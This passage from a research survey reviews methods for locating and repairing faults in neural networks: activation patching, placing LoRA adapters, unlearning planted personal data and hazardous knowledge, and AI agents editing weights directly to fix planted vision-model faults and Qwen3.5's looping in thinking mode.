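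$$P_S(x) = f_0\big(x \mid a_m \leftarrow a_m^{e}(x) \text{ for every } m \in S\big)$$

If fine-tuning changed only the modules in $S$, the patched model matches the specialist exactly, because each unchanged module receives the same inputs as in the specialist and so produces the same outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every module, so patching a small set only approximates the specialist.

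Suppose developers then train only the weights in or near $S$, producing a model $f_{\text{local}}$. If $R$ is the average loss on the specialist's subject, then

$$R(f_{\text{local}}) - R(f_e) \le K \big( \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert P_S - f_e \rVert}_{\text{patching gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert f_{\text{local}} - P_S \rVert}_{\text{realisability gap}} \big)$$

The patching gap is the average distance between the patched model's outputs and the specialist's. The realisability gap measures how closely the locally trained model imitates the patched model.

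The direct distance between two outputs is never greater than the distance through a third (the triangle inequality), so the average distance between $f_{\text{local}}$ and $f_e$ is at most the sum of the two gaps. The loss changes by at most $K$ times the change in output, so the difference in loss is at most $K$ times that sum. For the usual language-model loss, $K$ is $\sqrt{2}$ when the outputs are the scores before they become probabilities.

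When A deletes $x_2$, patching B has a patching gap of zero, but the realisability gap is at least 4 on those two inputs. When A flips the sign, patching E leaves the network faulty, so the patching gap is large even though training E solves the problem. The theorem therefore guarantees that a location with small gaps is good enough, but it doesn't rule out locations with large gaps. In practice, limited data and imperfect optimisation add error, and Asiaee's experiments didn't measure either gap directly.

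### How many modules carry the gain?

Asiaee first tested the patching method on a small transformer with 16 attention heads, three of them fine-tuned. The hardest version of the test also included three decoys, which were copies of the tuned heads with their outputs reduced to 5% of normal strength. The decoys' internal activity changed a lot but had little effect on the model's answer.

The overlap between the selected heads and the tuned ones is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Adding heads one by one, each time choosing the one whose patch helped most, gave an overlap of 0.80. Scoring each head's patch separately gave 0.64, and choosing the heads whose activity had changed most gave 0.48. Without the decoys, that last method found all three tuned heads every time, while separate patching gave only 0.60. The decoys affected patching less, but patching could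 miss the tuned heads even in a network this small.

The main experiment used Pythia-410M, an open language model with 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Asiaee fine-tuned it separately on three tests: GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects; and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". The score was the probability the model gave to the reference answer, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over its tokens. Patching the highest-ranked components from each specialist into the base model recovered these shares of the gain:

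| Test | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 16 | Share of gain from the end-of-sequence token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22% | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| MMLU | 74% | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| PubMedQA | 92% | 103% | 102% | 62% |

Shares above 100% mean the patched model scored slightly better than the specialist. The result was similar in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, where five components recovered 94% of the gain on PubMedQA.

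The last column makes the MMLU and PubMedQA results much less impressive. An MMLU answer is one letter followed by the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer, so most of the gain came from learning to stop after the letter. The MMLU specialist's accuracy was 23.9%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. The PubMedQA specialist answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions and was right 54.1% of the time, about the same as always giving the most common answer. In both cases, the five components seem mainly to encode when to stop and which answers to favour.

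GSM8K is a better test, because its worked solutions average 98 tokens and stopping accounts for little of the gain. The gain on GSM8K was spread over many more components. But accuracy rose only from 2.0% to 3.5%, so even this result is weak evidence about where a reliable skill would be.

The GSM8K specialist's modules also depended heavily on each other. Patching all its attention heads into the base model recovered 73.5% of the gain. Patching in all its MLP blocks made the base model worse by 1.6 times the size of the gain, but patching in both recovered the full gain. The tuned MLP blocks worked only when they received the tuned heads' outputs, an example of co-adaptation, in which modules trained together adjust to each other's outputs.

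### Adapters placed by patching

Asiaee then used the patching results to choose where to train. LoRA adapters covered 6, 12 or 18 of the model's 24 transformer blocks, at three ranks. Each block consists of one layer's attention and MLP parts. An adapter on all 24 blocks used a lower rank, so that every method had exactly the same number of trainable parameters. The adapters trained on 256 examples, and the table shows their average loss on test questions (lower is better).

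| Weights trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.173 | 4.527 | 9.726 |
| Adapters on blocks chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Adapters on random blocks | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Adapters on blocks that changed most in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Adapters on all blocks | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |
| All weights, using 1,024 examples | 1.051 | 0.714 | 1.350 |

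On GSM8K, placing adapters by patching gave worse results than placing them at random, and putting them in every block worked best. On the other two tests, patching gave the lowest average loss, but the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. PubMedQA is also an odd comparison because about 93% of its training answers were "yes", compared with about 55% of its test answers. The adapters may have done better than full fine-tuning there because they learned this bias less strongly.

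Even in its best setting, each adapter method fell about 12% to 13% short of the full fine-tuning gain on GSM8K. Patching all the heads and MLP blocks had reproduced the whole gain, so the shortfall probably depends more on what the adapters could learn from their data than on which blocks they covered.

The experiment wasn't a very strong test of attribution, though. Asiaee chose the blocks using only the scores of their attention heads. When each component was scored exactly by patching it alone, MLP blocks took three to five of the top five places in every test. The adapters also changed whole blocks, while the patching scores were for individual components. And when 18 of the 24 blocks were chosen, the placement methods could hardly differ, because two random selections of that size share 13.5 blocks on average.

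Smaller adapters didn't change the result. When they covered only one to three blocks, choosing the blocks by patching gave a loss 0.002 higher than choosing them at random on MMLU and 0.053 higher on PubMedQA, both within the margin of error. An adapter restricted to the top-ranked head in each of 18 blocks had a loss of 1.010 on PubMedQA, compared with 1.287 for an adapter of nearly the same size on the whole blocks. But most of that difference came from one of the three training runs, and both adapters answered "yes" to every question.

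### Personal data in known weights

No one knows where GPT-J stores a fact, so a failed edit could mean that tracing found the wrong place or that finding the right place didn't help. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by putting information into weights they had chosen in advance. They trained two OLMo language models, with about one billion and seven billion weights, on profiles of invented people that included details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the profiles into six groups, and training on each group could update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on ordinary text could still update all the weights.

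The task was to make the models forget details from three groups and keep details from the other three. Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, edits MLP blocks in a few early layers. MemFlex uses gradients to look for modules that the data to forget and the data to keep affect differently. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, without first choosing a location.

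The fourth method, OracleGrad, was given the true location. It used a very simple training method, raising the loss on the data to forget and lowering it on the data to keep, but changed only the weights assigned to the data to forget.

To measure precision, the researchers scored every weight by how much, or in what direction, a method had changed it. Precision is the probability that a random weight assigned to the forgotten data scores higher than a random weight outside that set, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the results were:

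| Method | Precision | Forgotten data still reproduced | Other data correctly reproduced | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

Each method's precision was similar across both models and all four kinds of personal data. AlphaEdit and MemFlex never exceeded 0.501, SimNPO ranged from 0.512 to 0.516, and OracleGrad ranged from 0.910 to 0.915. OracleGrad's precision was high by design, because it couldn't change any other weights.

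Knowing the true location helped most clearly by limiting damage to the model's other abilities. In the larger model, SimNPO reduced MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never reduced them by more than 1.5. OracleGrad also resulted in the fewest leaked email addresses after further training on other people's data, although SimNPO did equally well for phone and driving licence numbers.

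Precision wasn't always necessary for forgetting. MemFlex had a precision of 0.500 in the larger model, yet the model reproduced only 1.6% of the forgotten email data, the same as with OracleGrad. The model still gave the right answers for the data it was meant to keep, but the probability it assigned to those answers fell to almost zero. For phone numbers, both models forgot more with SimNPO than with OracleGrad.

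The target weights were scattered at random, so every eligible matrix contained about the same proportion of them, and no choice of whole modules could score much above 0.5. The low scores for AlphaEdit and MemFlex therefore don't show that the methods chose the wrong modules. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision inside the modules these methods edited and found no improvement. Neither measurement tests how well the methods would find a fault confined to one module.

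OracleGrad's success is also hard to attribute entirely to location, because the researchers didn't try the same training on all the weights or on a random set of equal size. Some of the benefit could have come from the training objective, or from limiting the changes to about 15% of the eligible weights.

### Do located modules beat random ones?

Other studies of removal have made some of these comparisons. Boglioni and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) as evidence that successful forgetting doesn't depend on training the parameters that attribution selects. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) interpret the same study more cautiously, as showing that training other parameters can also work. On that reading, attribution could still find a good place to train, just as module A is the faulty part of the small network even though training E would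 also fix the network.

Das and Roy tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry from three language models with about four to eight billion weights. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. They replaced a module's output on the hazardous question with its output on the harmless one to test whether the module was necessary for the right answer. They used the reverse patch to test whether the module's output on the hazardous question was enough to produce the knowledge. They ranked the modules by the sum of the two effects.

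They then applied the same intervention to the highest-ranked modules and to random sets of the same size. When the sets were small or medium-sized, intervening on the highest-ranked modules generally reduced hazardous knowledge much more. The gap narrowed for larger sets, where the random selection was more likely to include important modules.

This comparison measured only the models' loss of hazardous knowledge, not what else they lost. Results for the complete method suggest that the damage was fairly selective. Removing biology knowledge from Qwen3-8B reduced its accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8%, while its accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.2% on cybersecurity and from 59.9% to 59.3% on chemistry.

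The knowledge was concentrated in some modules but not confined to a few. The top 10% of modules accounted for 24% to 31% of the total effect, depending on the model and subject. Repeating the search with different random seeds gave similar sets of modules, with an average overlap of 0.65 to 0.74.

The complete method also did better than broader edits. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced average accuracy on the three hazardous subjects from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on general benchmarks. Raising the loss on hazardous questions across the whole model reduced accuracy to 39.8% and kept 87.4% of general performance, while a method that alters internal representations reduced accuracy to 42.9% and kept 94.0%. Das and Roy also filtered out changes likely to harm other abilities, so the methods differed in more than location. When they removed one part of their method at a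 time, though, removing the attribution step worsened the results most.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, were more sceptical after testing four ways of locating knowledge. None clearly beat untargeted edits. The most informative test used facts about film directors in Qwen3-1.7B. One method split the weights of several MLP layers into small components and deleted those that seemed to hold the facts. This was more selective than deleting random components, clearly in one of two trials and slightly in the other. But accuracy fell only from 90% to between 66% and 70% before the model began to lose related film facts. An untargeted method called RMU, which pushes the model's internal vectors for the target text towards a random direction, reduced accuracy by about 70 points. Proud and Fram didn't check what else RMU had damaged at that level, so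 its advantage may be smaller than it looks.

The other three tests were less informative about location. One method was meant to find components in a 67-million-weight model that could be deleted without side effects, but it failed even on the 34 facts used to develop it. Another edited features associated with a topic, but editing random features sometimes gave similar results. The last reset the model's input vectors for certain names. Recall of the associated facts fell to 6%, but the researchers couldn't establish how much of the knowledge had been in those vectors rather than in later layers.

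Das and Roy's results and the film-director test both suggest that located parts can be better targets than random parts of the same size. They differ on whether training the located parts also beats a good untargeted method, and the answer may depend on how much damage to other abilities is acceptable.

A narrow edit may also be safer for reasons unrelated to attribution. Proud and Fram used RMU to make Qwen3-8B worse at writing Perl while limiting the damage to its Python, Bash and general text. Editing only layer 6 met their targets in all five runs, while editing three or more layers met them in at most two of five. The researchers chose the stopping points afterwards, and the edits differed in placement and strength as well as number of layers. Even so, a single-layer edit can be useful without evidence that the ability sits in that layer.

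### Irrelevant or badly estimated?

The location of a fault can matter a great deal, but it matters less when many modules can make the correction. In the image classifiers that Lee and colleagues damaged with noise, the healthy parts usually couldn't make up for the damaged one. Replacing a fact in GPT-J is a different kind of task, because an edit to almost any layer can supply the new answer.

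Poor attribution is also part of the problem. Patching missed some of the tuned heads in Asiaee's small transformer, and the adapter experiment ignored the MLP blocks' scores. But better attribution wouldn't remove the mismatch between patching and training.

The size of the change also affects how much location matters. In Syed's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, changing 1,398 chosen weights worked far better than changing random ones, but the advantage largely disappeared at 139,750 weights. Das and Roy found that the advantage also shrank as they edited more modules. Asiaee found no advantage even with adapters on a single block, but the smallest of these had 65,536 trainable parameters, nearly 50 times as many as Syed's smaller edit.

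Attribution may help more with removing an ability than with teaching a correct response. Disrupting a module that an ability depends on can be enough to remove the ability, and patching or ablation tests that dependence directly. Teaching a correct response requires weights that can produce it from the inputs they receive, and training data that leads them to it. Patching scores don't measure either condition. A developer who wants to correct a failure can use the scores to shortlist modules, then run short training trials on those modules and on random modules of the same size.

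## Which faults can be undone by editing a few weights?

Once attribution has produced a shortlist of modules, a developer can either train them or work out the correction and write it directly into the weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave the second job to an AI agent. The agent is a language model that can usually run code, inspect another network's weights and run that network a limited number of times. It then submits numbers to add to that network's weights, without computing any gradients.

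If editing only a few weights makes the network work, the fault can be repaired locally, though the edit may be compensating for a fault that began elsewhere.

### Faults planted in vision models

Li and colleagues, whose agent compared each layer's activity with its stored statistics, damaged four vision models. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 classify images, DeepLabV3 labels every pixel, and Faster R-CNN draws boxes around objects. The faults imitate mistakes that can happen when engineers move a model from one software system to another:

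- Images arrive with inverted colours, with the colour channels in the wrong order, or rotated by 90 degrees.
- Conversion software flips a layer's kernels (the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image), shuffles its input channels, exchanges two neighbouring blocks, overwrites rows with noise or resets the normalisation statistics.
- The outputs come in a different order from the one the next program expects, or the detector's score for "background" is too high.

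The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, could run each network up to 50 times, on at most 500 images each time for the classifiers and 200 for the other models. In 141 of the 183 runs it didn't know whether there was a fault. It repaired 123 of the 162 damaged models, where a repair means a recovery of at least 0.8, and edited none of the 21 healthy ones.

The table gives the median recovery from three runs for some of the faults. The scripts are standard repairs that Li and colleagues chose before the agent ran. Last-layer training appears only for the detector.

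| Model and fault | Agent | Scripts | Last layer trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, flipped kernels | 1.00 | 0.18 | | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, noise in eight rows | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16, flipped kernels | 1.00 | 0.00 | | −0.62 |
| DeepLabV3, flipped kernels | 1.00 | 0.32 | | 0.69 |
| Faster R-CNN, background score too high | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.09 |
| Faster R-CNN, box coordinates reordered | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
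| Faster R-CNN, reset statistics | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Faster R-CNN, flipped kernels | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.28 |

Fine-tuning used only 500 labelled images for the classifiers and 200 for the other two models. Full fine-tuning on so few images lowered the accuracy of healthy classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points, so the training itself probably caused some of the negative recoveries. Fine-tuning would probably do better with more images.

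The comparison also provides little evidence about localised retraining, because Li and colleagues trained either the last layer or the whole network. Only the faults in the detector's outputs were in the last layer. Training that layer worked much better than training the whole network for the background score. It worked slightly worse for the box coordinates, where neither method worked well.

### Why a correct diagnosis was usually enough

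The agent repaired the network in 115 of the 124 runs where it correctly named the fault and its location, in 8 of the 25 where its diagnosis was partly correct, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong.

Most of these faults are easy to reverse once someone knows what they are. Flipping a kernel a second time restores it. If software has stored the weights (1, 2, 3) as (3, 2, 1), the repair adds (−2, 0, 2). Exchanged blocks and swapped coordinates can also be restored by repeating the exchange or swap. Such a repair can be simple even when it changes many weights. A convolution with 3 × 3 kernels, 256 input channels and 256 output channels has 589,824 weights. Flipping its kernels moves eight-ninths of them, but the agent only has to discover which layer to flip.

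An edit can even correct a fault outside the network. Suppose the first layer should compute $wx + b$ but receives the inverted image, $1 - x$. Changing $w$ to $-w$ and $b$ to $b + w$ cancels the inversion:

$$-w(1 - x) + (b + w) = wx + b$$

The background score required a less obvious argument. The detector's classifier adds a number called a bias, $\beta_k$, to the score of each class $k$. If $p_k$ is the probability it gives to class $k$, the gradient of the usual loss is

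$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the right class} \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the biases, which starts close to zero. After Li and colleagues added exactly 6, the damaged detector's biases summed to 6.03, with nearly all of it in the background class. In two of the three runs, the agent subtracted this excess without using any labels.

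Shuffled channels are harder. Knowing that a layer's 256 input channels are out of order still leaves about $10^{507}$ possible orders. The agent has to estimate the right one, $\hat{\pi}$, by matching channels:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{c} C_{c,\pi(c)}$$

The cost $C_{c,c'}$ is low when the weights for input $c$ seem to belong with output $c'$ of the previous layer. If some channels look alike, the match will be partly wrong. The agent solved this problem in all three runs on ResNet-50. On DeepLabV3, it found the shuffled layer every time but recovered the channel order in only one run. In the other two, it switched off the damaged branch, which gave recoveries of 0.27 and 0.29.

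Reset statistics are hard to repair because the original values came from training images that the agent didn't have. The agent identified the fault in all three runs on the detector, but estimating the values from new images gave recoveries of only 0.59 to 0.72.

Large faults again hid smaller ones. In ViT-B/16, Li and colleagues combined inverted images with a weight matrix stored the wrong way round. The agent never found both faults, yet correcting the inversion alone gave recoveries of 0.92 to 0.94. The remaining loss was hard to distinguish from chance because, at 70% accuracy, the standard error on 500 images is about two percentage points. A second fault that lowers accuracy by one or two points is therefore easily missed.

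A script can also make many of these repairs without an agent. After the main tests, Li and colleagues wrote one that checked for the types of fault they had planted. It repaired 30 of 48 segmentation and detection models, compared with the agent's 33. But the agent didn't need a list of fault types. On five new types of fault in DeepLabV3, it repaired all 15 models, while the script repaired four. The agent identified kernels that had shifted by one position, for instance, by their off-centre pattern of large weights.

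The agent also didn't depend on remembering the public weights. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeepLabV3 privately and rearranged its internal channels, the agent still repaired eight of nine damaged copies. But every fault was a transformation with an exact or nearly exact inverse, and ordinary training failures may not have one.

### Clues left by planting a fault

A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one. *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair* (Aluguvelly, 2026) damaged two small models that answer questions about images, SmolVLM-256M and LFM2-VL-450M, so that a method's changes could be checked weight by weight, as with the personal data planted in LACUNA. The main fault multiplied a quarter of the rows in one matrix by various factors, added noise to 1% of the weights in another matrix, and reversed the signs of some rows in a third.

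The agent in this study was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It raised SmolVLM's accuracy on questions about position from 38.5% to 83.9%, compared with 83.3% before the damage. It also returned every rescaled weight to its exact original value.

It could do this because the original weights had 16-bit precision but the files used 32 bits per number, so the last 16 bits of every healthy weight were zero. Multiplying a row by some factor filled those bits. Similarly, if all healthy weights were whole numbers, multiplying a row by 1.4 would turn 3 into 4.2 and 6 into 8.4. The decimals would show which row had changed, and 1.4 could be identified as the factor because dividing by it makes the numbers whole again.

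Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits, which in the comparison would turn 4.2 into 4. The models gave the same answers as before to every test question, but the agent could no longer repair them. SmolVLM stayed at 38.8%, and LFM2-VL gained 3.6 points, compared with 17.1 without rounding. Results from planted faults can therefore depend on a clue that a real failure may not leave. Flipping or shuffling weights avoids this problem because it changes only the positions of the stored numbers.

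For the same reason, swaps were hard to find here. When Aluguvelly exchanged columns in SmolVLM's matrix, the agent repaired nothing until the prompt included a hint that columns had been swapped. It then undid 1,531 of 1,536 swaps and brought accuracy back to normal, but a similar hint about swapped rows didn't help.

Rounding does leave a weaker clue to rescaled rows. Multiplying whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding never gives 2, 5 or 9, for example, so a rescaled row has gaps in the values it contains. On SmolVLM, the agent mostly needed a hint to look for such patterns. Aluguvelly compared the hinted agent with gradient training of the damaged matrix on six rounded copies of the model:

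| Method | Gain in accuracy (points) | Average reduction in distance from the original matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with hint | 19.7 | 84% |
| LoRA | 25.3 | None |
| Ordinary gradient training | 36.5 | None |

Gradient training regained the most accuracy, but it returned at most one damaged weight to its original value and instead found different weights that gave the right answers. Some of the gain may have come from ordinary learning, since the same training raised the average accuracy of undamaged copies by 4.7 points.

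This is the better method for a developer who only needs to improve answers on a known task. But as in the small example network, weights that compensate for a fault may fail on behaviour the training examples didn't cover, whereas restoring the original weights restores everything that depended on them.

On three other copies of SmolVLM, Aluguvelly used gradient training on only the quarter of the matrix's rows whose sizes were most unusual, and accuracy again rose by 36.5 points. An agent limited to the same rows raised accuracy by 11.5 points, although one of its three runs produced no valid edit. On LFM2-VL, training the selected rows raised accuracy by only 4.2 points, compared with 13.5 for training the whole matrix, but each method was tested only once.

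### How an agent stopped Qwen's loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B gets stuck in loops in thinking mode, a fault that nobody introduced deliberately. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics without using gradients. GPT-6 Astra could run code and make up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of problems or texts. Its edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%. Syed tested the same model with a much shorter limit, so the scores are not directly comparable.

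Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out how the edit works:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained useful reasoning, and the other was a looping version of it.
2. It ran the texts through the model and averaged the residual stream vectors for each kind. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction $u$.
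3. It looked at the last weight matrix in the MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19. The output of such a matrix is a weighted sum of its columns, and each column $w_j$ points partly along $u$.
4. It subtracted a multiple $\alpha$ of that part from selected columns:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \alpha \, (u^{\top} w_j) \, u$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the column's contribution along $u$. With $\alpha = 6$, a column that used to add $a$ now adds $-5a$, which pushes the model away from looping. The final edit used $\alpha = 6$ on 64 columns in each layer. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights in total.

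Astra reached this version by testing edits on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

Reversing these columns' contribution worked better than removing it, though removing it should have been enough if the columns were the only cause of the loops. This suggests that the edit also counteracts signals from other parts of the model. Syed's repair of the same fault also suggests that other parts are involved, since it mostly changed weights in the first three layers. Two edits in different places can each stop many of the loops, so neither place is clearly the faulty module.

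The search itself may be unreliable. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once at each budget. The edit it found with 25 forward passes instead of 50 scored just 14.1% on MATH-500. That edit also scored 39.9% on instruction following, lower than the 49.0% from a run with ten passes.

### A form of steering

Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as a sign that language models will soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights. Several researchers replied that the method was already familiar. Goedecke argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that a competent human researcher would have followed the same steps. Honnibal distinguishes this experiment in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (2026) from others in which Astra read raw weights without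 code. Those experiments involved networks with at most 172,000 weights, whereas the Qwen repair relied on Python programs and repeated tests.

Every selected column changes by a multiple of $u$, so this is a rank-one edit like ROME's. If $v$ lists the multiples and $h$ is the activity of the block's neurons, the edit adds $(v \cdot h) \, u$ to the residual stream. This is steering, which Han and colleagues also tried, but here the strength of the added vector depends on what the model is processing. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and shows that training $v$ improves the repair further. It also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much more effective direction than the model's real answers did.

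Barry replaced Astra's search for $v$, which took about eight hours, with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. It looks for the smallest $v$ that pushes looping tokens away from $u$ and leaves productive ones almost alone:

$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} v \cdot h_t \le -\delta & \text{for looping tokens } t \\ |v \cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon & \text{for productive tokens } t \end{cases}$$

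No $v$ meets every condition, so the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of $v$ to zero. Barry kept the eight most important columns in each layer.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% |
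| Linear program, direction from real answers | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% |

The linear program did as well as Astra with an eighth of the changes. It still used the two layers that Astra had picked, so it replaced the search for how large the edit should be, but not the search for where to make it. Li and colleagues' script was similar in that they wrote it after seeing which faults their agent had found.

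### What happens with thinking mode off

Qwen's developers warn that this model is prone to looping in thinking mode, which they leave off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that a GitHub user ran the unedited model with thinking off, the recommended sampling settings and the same token limit as Takehi and colleagues. The model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the user counted answers. Six of 2,000 answers hit the token limit, compared with about 1,860 in thinking mode.

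Changing the settings can therefore recover essentially all of the gain without an edit. But the test changed both the mode and the sampling, so it doesn't show what different sampling would do in thinking mode. The token limit also matters, since the score with thinking off fell to 30.0% at a limit of 8,000 tokens. Syed measured 41.0% at only 4,096 tokens, so other details of the set-up must matter too.

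Jonathan Coletti ran both versions of the model in both modes. Novaknown gives these scores on MATH-500:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited | 50.2% | 43.6% |

With the unedited model's score in non-thinking mode as the fault-free reference, the edit has a recovery of (50.2 − 7.4) / (45.8 − 7.4), or 1.11, close to the 1.07 for Syed's smallest edit. But the edit made the model slightly worse for anyone who already keeps thinking mode off. Takehi and colleagues reply that turning the mode off raises the score without fixing the weights. That is a fair answer if a developer needs thinking mode, but the edit still didn't improve mathematical ability sixfold.

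### Obstacles and missing abilities

Takehi and colleagues conclude that an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability but can't add an ability the model lacks. One sign of an obstacle is that the network succeeds under some other condition. Qwen3.5-0.8B solves many of the same problems with thinking mode off, so the loops were an obstacle. Gemma 3 270M, a smaller language model that rarely loops, scored 6.8% on MATH-500, and Astra's best edit raised that to only 7.7%.

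In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) studied a similar case with $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot controller with 3.62 billion weights that turns images and written instructions into movements. In simulation, it could turn on a stove when the instruction used familiar words, but it picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source".

Astra repaired this by editing the embedding table, which stores one vector for every token the model can read. It moved the vectors for 65 troublesome tokens towards those of familiar words such as "stove" and "bowl":

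$$E'_i = (1 - \alpha_i) E_i + \alpha_i \bar{E}_{T_i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the old vector for token $i$, $\bar{E}_{T_i}$ is the average vector of the chosen familiar words, and $\alpha_i$ is between 0.5 and 1. When $\alpha_i$ is 1 and there is only one familiar word, the model processes token $i$ exactly as if the instruction contained that word.

On 765 reworded instructions that Astra hadn't seen, the success rate rose from 86.3% to 92.0%. The edit fixed 48 failures and broke four successes. Two other sessions gave smaller gains, to 89.4% and 88.0%. Moving the same vectors by equal distances in random directions gave 85.2%. Fully replacing them with Astra's chosen vectors gave 90.5%, so most of the benefit came from identifying which words to treat as synonyms.

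The side effects are unusually easy to predict. An instruction without any of the 65 tokens never uses an edited row, so the controller computes the same thing as before. None of the 430 such test instructions changed from success to failure or from failure to success. But the edit applies to an edited token in every context, including those where the token means something else.

Other robot failures were harder to fix. In 13 further sessions with different controllers and tests, Astra discarded 12 of its edits after checking them, and the one it kept brought no significant improvement. Two of the discarded edits raised the success rate in later tests, so Zhang and colleagues don't treat the result as proof that editing can't add an ability. Coelho and Solowjow's edits show that small changes can sometimes correct movements too.

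Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, tested the distinction on several kinds of failure in one model. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, which can also process images, on six tasks, with two budgets of forward passes for each. The table shows results on private test data for five of the tasks. Error rates are the number of wrong characters or words divided by the number in the correct text, and can exceed 1 if the model writes far too much.

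| Task and measure | Before | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| English documents, character errors | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| English handwriting, word errors | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| English handwriting, character errors | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Arabic handwriting, character errors | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Arabic tables, character errors | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Visual mathematics, accuracy | 24.8% | 19.9% | 17.1% |

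The improvements came mostly from changes in how the model formatted its answers. For English documents, the model usually began with web-page code before the edit, but it read the page well once it had started in the right format, so the edit changed the first token. For English handwriting, the dataset's correct answers put a space before punctuation marks, and the edit taught the model to do the same. This corrected many "words" but hardly any characters.

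Even a formatting fault can be hard to remove. Suppose a model starts its output with web-page code 80% of the time, another wrong format 15%, and the correct format 5%. Blocking the web-page code leaves the other two openings in the same 3:1 ratio, so the model starts with the other wrong format 75% of the time. Hennara and colleagues repeatedly saw one wrong format replace another in this way on English documents.

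The model's failure to read Arabic handwriting looks more like a missing ability. The agent calculated that even perfectly boosting the model's top-ranked token would raise the probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. The smaller-budget edit made the output more consistent, but the model still misread the script, with a word error rate of 0.99.

The mathematics task shows that an agent can mistake useful behaviour for an obstacle. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and about two-thirds of them reached the limit before they were finished. The model was right in 67% to 75% of the answers it finished and 4% to 7% of those it didn't. The agent therefore made the answers shorter, which raised accuracy on practice problems by about four points. Accuracy fell on the harder private test, although the smaller of the two falls, 12 questions out of 246, could be due to chance. The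 longer answers contained reasoning that the model needed, unlike the loops in the text-only experiment, which had contributed nothing to the answers.

Edits can add abilities to very small networks. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a network whose weights were all zero and asked it to write a player for a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Astra first designed a simple program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then translated the program into weights. Maier reports that the resulting network scored 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network trained for 500 million steps, though Astra's networks did worse than trained ones on two other games.

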